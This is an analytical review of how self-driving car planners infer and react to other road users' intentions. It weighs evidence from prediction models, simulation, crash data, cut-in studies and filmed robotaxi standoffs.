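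When Makansi and colleagues trained the same network on the movements of professional basketball players, removing the other players raised its average error by 36%. So the network can learn interaction when the data contain a lot of it. The most likely explanation for the traffic result is that in most recorded driving, a car's own recent motion predicts the next few seconds well enough.

*CausalAgents* (2022) found that later predictors responded to other road users, but not only to the relevant ones. Removing people and cars that had no influence on the test car shifted the forecasts, although removing the same number of relevant ones shifted them more. A model that predicted everyone jointly was less robust than one that predicted each road user separately, perhaps because irrelevant ones affected its forecasts more. When a planner uses predictors like these to compare "edge over" with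 "wait", some of the difference between the forecasts may be noise rather than the driver's response.

### Labels from a simulator

Li and colleagues made up for the missing labels by simulating traffic. Their simulator assigns each driver a trait and an intention, which serve as the labels for training. A neural network learns from this traffic to classify each driver as conservative or aggressive and as yielding or not. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses those classifications to decide when the automated car should turn left.

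They compared five ways of joining the two networks. The best kept them separate, trained the driving network on the true labels and tested it with inferred ones. It raised the share of turns the car completed by 76.9% relative to a car without inference. Training on inferred labels worked less well because early classification mistakes interfered with the driving network's learning.

The car's decisions depended on the driver types it inferred. When the researchers randomly relabelled conservative drivers as aggressive, the car waited more and ran out of time more often. When they relabelled aggressive drivers as conservative, it crashed more. The inference helped most when they raised the share of aggressive drivers from the 50% used in training to 70% or 90%. Most of the remaining collisions came from misjudging drivers or mispredicting their paths.

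This is good evidence that knowing drivers' intentions helps a planner, but much weaker evidence that a car could infer them on a real road. Simulated drivers yield by braking as if a stationary car stood at the stop line or the point of conflict, so the network learns to recognise that rule. Real drivers may instead yield by easing off the accelerator early or leaving a longer gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real traits are more complicated than two categories and that true labels may be hard to get. They plan to replace the labels with latent variables, which would bring back the problem of interpreting the categories.

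### Whether a planner still needs an intention variable

Large prediction models offer a way to do without named intentions. Engineers at Waymo, in a report by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much as the Waymo Open Motion clips contain. The models work like the ones that generate text. They divide movement into a fixed set of small steps, called tokens, and predict the next token for each of eight road users from everything that has happened before:

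$$P(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{i=1}^{8} P\left(a_t^i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, S\right)$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^i$ is the token for road user $i$ at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the set of all eight tokens at that step. The formula has no term for intention, and nobody has to choose a probability of switching from one intention to another. But the model draws a new token at every step, so a simulated driver can change their mind, starting to make room and then closing the gap, about as often as drivers did in similar recorded scenes.

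As the engineers used more computing for training, prediction error fell along a power law and the models drove better in closed-loop simulation. For the same amount of training computation, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best driving model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need more examples instead of more parameters, because the less common kinds of driving are so rare in the data. If so, more training data would directly address the rarity of close negotiations.

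The step-by-step design also meets Tang and colleagues' requirement, because each prediction uses only earlier steps. A planner can test what happens if the automated car edges over by fixing that car's tokens and letting the model generate everyone else's. Distelzweig and colleagues did this in *INTERACT* with an existing token model, SMART, without retraining it. They note that purpose-built conditional predictors are often less accurate, because the same network also has to learn to plan.

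Such a model can detect that the follower in the merging example isn't making room, so it won't wrongly apply the 93% figure. Its next prediction depends on the bold merges in its training data. A larger dataset might contain 40,000 of these instead of four, which would solve the problem of small numbers. But the selection bias would remain, because these would still be merges that people chose to make, some of them because of a signal that no sensor recorded.

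Testing in simulation may not expose the error. If the simulated traffic comes from the same kind of model as the planner's forecasts, the simulated followers will give way as readily as forecast. The closed-loop gains are therefore better evidence that large models drive competently in ordinary traffic than that they predict how other drivers respond to unusual moves.

An explicit intention variable is useful in practice, although in theory a planner doesn't need one. A belief only summarizes what the planner has seen, so a policy based on the full history can do anything that one based on beliefs can. But updating one probability takes a few multiplications, while a search through possible histories has to run a large network at every branch. The variable also lets engineers add knowledge that the recordings lack, such as a one-in-five chance that a nudge annoys a willing driver. After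 a crash, investigators can check the probability the car had assigned to the other driver yielding.

That last benefit holds only if the variable represents what its name suggests. A variable labelled "yield" that actually tracks relative speed is worse than having no such variable, because people will believe the label.

Reasoning models for driving partly return to naming intentions. *The next generation of driverless cars will have to think* (Hao, 2026) describes Nvidia's Alpamayo, the family of models that Cole's thesis on predictable driving started from. Engineers and regulators can inspect its reasoning steps to see why the car slowed or waited. A step might state another driver's intention in ordinary words, such as "the driver behind is making room". Hao expects this reasoning to help in rare situations that pattern recognition handles badly, but gives no measurements. Hao also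 thinks the models are too demanding to run directly in cars and are more likely to serve as research tools whose results engineers pass on to smaller systems.

A sentence is also hard to plan with because it doesn't come with a probability that the planner can compare with a 95% threshold or reduce as the evidence gets old. The trace explains the car's behaviour only if the car acted on it.

For now, the most sensible approach seems to be to use a large model to forecast motion and a small explicit belief about the intentions of the few drivers with whom the car is negotiating. Neither part can learn from ordinary recordings how people respond to moves that human drivers rarely make, so somebody still has to find that out another way.

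A randomized experiment could measure how edging over affects whether the follower makes room. Whenever an automated car was free either to wait or to edge over, it would choose at random, so its choice couldn't depend on anything the follower was doing, seen or unseen. The difference in how often followers made room would then measure the effect of edging over. By the usual standards for such trials, telling a 60% rate from a 70% rate would take about 360 encounters in which the car waited and another 360 in which it edged over. A fleet could collect those quickly, although the experiment would involve drivers who hadn't agreed to take part.

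## What drivers and public roads show

A randomised fleet trial would provide some of the strongest evidence on planners that track other drivers' intentions, but most results come from weaker types of study.

### The ladder of evidence

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers that follow the planner's own model | Whether the planner works when its assumptions are true | Whether people behave that way |
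| Closed-loop tests with drivers learned from recordings | Whether the planner copes with ordinary reactions | How people respond to moves that are rare in the recordings |
| People in driving simulators | How people respond to a chosen manoeuvre when everything else stays the same | Whether they would do the same if a crash could hurt them |
| Test tracks | Whether the response survives real vehicles, weather and sensor errors | How people behave when they don't know they are in a test |
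| Public service | How often things go wrong in ordinary traffic | Why they go wrong, since outsiders can't see what the planner believed |

Chakravarty and colleagues reported a 96% success rate for merges, which belongs in the top row because their simulated drivers reacted predictably to probes. Results often change one or two rows down. When Sadigh and colleagues tested ten people in a driving simulator, the participants changed speed in the direction the planner predicted, but not by the predicted amount.

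Small tests also can't rule out rare failures. If a car has no failures in $n$ independent encounters, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind a vehicle that pulled away, cruised and then braked hard. Autoware never hit the vehicle ahead, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a collision.

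Autoware passed the safety test partly by staying far behind the vehicle ahead. Its shortest time gap while cruising had a median of 8.5 seconds, while the assessment's normal range ends at 2.2 seconds. At 15 metres per second, 8.5 seconds is 128 metres, which leaves room for several cars to move in. When the vehicle ahead set off, Autoware typically followed 2.0 seconds later, and the assessment rated 104 of the 120 starts as conservative. A car can therefore pass a safety test like this one without being able to negotiate with other drivers.

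*Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving* took a simpler planner from simulation to a real car. The method predicts whether vehicles near a roundabout or turn will collide with the car's planned path, then decides whether to yield or go. On real data, it handled 87% of the places where it had to yield. Failures aren't necessarily crashes, but a taxi that mishandled one junction in eight would soon hold up traffic.

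### Yielding on video

Companies rarely let outsiders study their cars' behaviour in detail, so Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen used YouTube videos. For *The Halting Problem* they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, most of it filmed by enthusiasts in the back seat, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The cars were Waymos and Teslas. The researchers focused on yielding and studied individual encounters closely instead of counting large numbers of them.

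In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross just as the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement.

Brown attributes this to the car's failure to understand the signals, which is the natural reading, but the footage fits at least two kinds of failure. The software may have ignored the wave altogether. Or, as the four people stood still for 11 seconds, its estimate of the probability that they would keep waiting may have slowly risen, so that the car set off just as they changed their minds because it had stopped. A switching probability tied to the car's own actions is meant to prevent the second failure. Finding out which one happened would require the planner's internal record.

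Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* describes a second case, in which a self-driving car had right of way at a junction but let five other cars go first. According to Brown, the other drivers slowed to offer the car its turn, and it didn't recognise the offer. A driver who slows for a car and gets no response after a second or two will usually go, so a planner that needs longer than that to infer the driver's intention with confidence will keep responding too late.

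Brown's more recent filming in the United States points to the same trouble with timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he describes self-driving cars that pull up at a four-way stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding them for long periods, disagrees that a car can stop whenever it is unsure. "In human interaction, there is no 'time-out mode'," she says, because other people read a stop as a message. She argues that if they make room, the vehicle should take the opportunity quickly.

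These studies are good evidence that the failures happen and of what they look like from outside. They can't show how common the failures are, because people don't upload a random sample of their journeys. Someone who films a car for fun may prefer to show its successes or its mistakes. The YouTube footage also dates from 2023 or earlier, and the software has changed a lot since.

### Crashes and disengagements

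Crash records give rates, but only for encounters that ended in a crash. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that federal rules require for automated vehicles. State databases include human drivers' crashes only if police recorded them. To make the crashes comparable, the researchers read the accounts of the driverless cars' incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

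Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The last figure is relevant to intentions because a car that stops unexpectedly should get hit from behind more often. Waymo's cars get hit from behind less often than human drivers do, which counts against the idea that hesitation causes a lot of crashes. But the improvement is much smaller than for crashes overall, so being hit from behind makes up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' ($0.60/0.32 \approx 1.9$). The crash rates alone don't show whether some of those crashes come from surprising stops or whether the cars have avoided most other kinds of crash and been left with the kind that a driver can do least about.

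They also leave out most cases of misjudged intentions. They would not include the family at the kerb or a car that let five others go first.

A disengagement is a moment during testing when the software gives up control or the safety driver takes over. California makes companies report their disengagements every year. Li and colleagues' *Pride and Prejudice*, which models lane changes as persuasion, states that more than 31% of disengagements involve failures to anticipate other road users or unwanted manoeuvres. It cites California's reports for 2024 but doesn't show which entries the figure includes.

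Even if the count is right, the figure is weak evidence that intentions are important. It combines two categories, and an unwanted manoeuvre, such as braking for a plastic bag, may have nothing to do with other drivers. Companies also write their own descriptions of what went wrong, and the company with the most disengagements has the most influence on the total. The share can even rise while driving improves. If a company halves its sensor faults and changes nothing else, misjudged road users will account for a larger share of the remaining disengagements.

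### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

If a car always gives way, everyone else does best by going first. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to make this argument about pedestrians in 2018, and it applies to drivers too. The largest test of it on real roads is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026). They searched 25,906 clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for moments when a human driver changed lane and ended up close in front of another vehicle, then compared cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car with those ahead of nearby human drivers.

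| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap left behind the entering car | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, similar speeds only | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers left about two metres less space in front of the Waymo car, and the difference remained when the researchers compared only events at similar speeds. But the very shortest gaps were less common in front of the Waymo car. This fits poorly with the view that drivers are bullying the car, since drivers who were would presumably take the shortest gaps too.

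Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car that they know won't resist, or they may have learned that it brakes smoothly and judge, correctly, that a shorter gap is safe. As evidence of exploitation, they cite the larger speed difference at entry, 6.9 km/h with the Waymo car compared with 3.8 km/h with human drivers, which they describe as drivers closing in faster. But the entering car is in front, so if it is the faster of the two, the gap is growing. By the paper's own count, the gap was not closing in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car. A short gap is safer when it is growing than when it is closing, so this evidence supports sensible judgment at least as much as exploitation.

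For the Waymo car, the median of the smallest separation during the lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. This is also odd, because the smallest separation in a lane change can't exceed the separation at any moment in it. The two distances were probably measured between different points on the vehicles, but the mismatch makes a two-metre difference harder to rely on.

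The recordings also contain only gaps that drivers took. Researchers can't tell whether people are bolder with automated cars without also knowing which gaps they refused. Alhuraish and colleagues concede that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create the room for these manoeuvres. The counts also don't show whether drivers cut in on the Waymo car more often than on human-driven cars, because each clip has one Waymo car and may have many human-driven ones.

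Experiments avoid some of this problem because researchers choose what the driver meets. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, cited in the cut-in study, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated car, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a supervised web experiment with 36 drivers. Those with aggressive or moderate driving styles were more likely to behave aggressively towards automated cars than towards human drivers. They also felt more anxious and less comfortable, so contempt for a timid machine may not fully explain their behaviour. Their answers came from questionnaires, and they may have reported more aggression than they would show on the road.

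Close following has other explanations too. *Beyond behavioural change* used recordings from Lyft's automated cars to study why people leave shorter time gaps behind automated cars than behind human drivers. It found that all three mechanisms it examined contributed, and that steady, uniform driving was important for short gaps. A driver can reasonably follow closer behind a car that doesn't lurch. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* can separate such effects because its participants followed a simulated car that either looked automated or didn't, and that drove either like an automated car or like a person. The car's appearance should matter if people exploit cars they recognise as automated, but not if they respond only to how the car drives.

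Some evidence points the other way. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in which pedestrians were more careful around automated vehicles than around ordinary ones in most scenarios, apparently because they thought the automated vehicles were more dangerous. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that the share of following time people spent at short gaps in a driving simulator fell from 28.5% to 18.1% when more of the trucks around them were automated.

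The truck study's more important result for planners is that a single driver's preferred time gap varied more from one episode of following to the next than it did between drivers. This was true even though drivers differed from one another in lasting ways, and those differences had larger effects than anything the experiment varied. The trait-based planners described earlier treat the gap as one fixed number per person. If the result holds on real roads, which nobody has yet checked, watching a driver for a minute is less useful for predicting her next minute than a fixed gap implies. This doesn't show that her intentions change within seconds, because the variation is between episodes and may come from the traffic as much as from her.

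People probably leave automated cars less room in some situations. It is unclear how much of this is deliberate exploitation, but the planner has to handle the shorter gaps either way. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least two metres. This deals with the immediate risk, but a car that drops further back after every cut-in encourages more of them.

### What operators say about assertive driving

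Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A person would cross the double yellow line to pass it, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

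The article's other evidence comes from passengers, bystanders and the reporter. A pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was no longer in front of it. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Human drivers do this too, and it is reasonable because the neighbouring car shields both of them. However, a driver waiting on the cross street then has to expect two cars to go at once, when under the rules only one should.

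Bindley also reports Waymo's own figure, that its cars have 91% fewer crashes than human drivers in which someone is seriously injured or worse. Like the insurance institute's 68%, this figure doesn't separate driving before and after the cars became more assertive, so neither shows whether the change made them safer or more dangerous.

Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents of rule-breaking, and his remarks don't explain the mechanism. A company could make a car more assertive by lowering how likely another driver must be to yield before the car moves in, by having it accept shorter gaps, or by letting it edge forward to see how people respond. Lowering the required probability leads to more of the mistakes the planner already makes, while edging forward can provoke a driver who would have given way. Waymo's engineers have published research on models that forecast several road users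 together, but that doesn't establish what software the taxis run, or whether they estimate how likely a driver is to change her mind. Brown's team called the cars' performance on the road a trade secret, according to the University of Copenhagen, and the answers to these questions remain largely undisclosed.

Waymo has disclosed more about how it compares its cars with human drivers. It worked with researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) to develop a model of how drivers respond to an imminent crash, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) explains that earlier models usually covered one part of the response, such as reaction time or steering. The new model combines these parts, simulating how a driver recognises danger, predicts how the situation will develop and chooses an evasive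 manoeuvre, within the limits of human perception.

The researchers compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle enters the lane, and a car fails to yield. Given the same information as the drivers, the model started braking after realistic delays and chose between braking and steering much as the drivers did. Waymo uses it as a benchmark for its own cars.

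For a planner that negotiates with other drivers, the model covers what happens after negotiation fails. It could improve the second row of the ladder, because a car that cuts in assuming the other driver will brake at once would do worse in simulation if that driver reacted as late as a person does. The model can't predict whether the driver would have made room two seconds earlier.

### Three robotaxis in a narrow street

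Assertiveness works on people because most of them eventually give way. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Amazon's Zoox blocking one another in a street, and Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell*. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), this happened in Austin, Texas, the only city where all three companies carry passengers. Tesla had opened the Cybercab service to the public there on 4 September.

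The video shows the Waymo and the Zoox facing each other on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, with the Cybercab also caught in the standoff. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward and wouldn't give way, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and moved back and forth several times without resolving the standoff.

Anything beyond what the video shows is inference. 凤凰网 blames the fact that each company's software decides independently and the cars can't communicate across brands. It says people would have settled the matter with eye contact or a gesture. Herger suggests that software trained on erratic human behaviour is now encountering machines that are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible, but the video can't confirm them because it doesn't show what any of the cars predicted or whether remote staff were involved.

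The details don't fit the structural explanation well. One car edging forward and another backing away is what a successful negotiation looks like. If the Cybercab really was trying to give way, the problem may have been a lack of space more than a lack of agreement, perhaps because a third vehicle or a row of parked cars blocked the only place to retreat to.

Cars from the same manufacturer can deadlock too. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes three Waymos that blocked a steep, narrow street in San Francisco after two of them touched. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports another Austin standoff, which began with a driving error when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane, and only then became a problem of negotiation.

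A lack of convention can still cause a deadlock by itself, as with the cars Brown saw starting and stopping together at four-way stops. If two cars begin waiting at the same moment and each goes after a fixed two seconds, they will start together, stop together and repeat this indefinitely. If each instead tosses a coin every two seconds to decide whether to go, exactly one goes in half of the rounds, so the standoff lasts two rounds on average, and neither car has to understand the other. Computer networks also use random delays to resolve conflicts when two machines try to transmit at once.

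Chance helps less in a narrow street, where one car has to reverse and only some of them may have room. The companies would need a rule, such as that the car nearest to a passing place backs up, and all the cars would have to agree on which one that is. The cars could settle this by radio if the companies adopted a common message format. Human drivers would have no such radio, so the cars would still have to make room in a way that people can understand.
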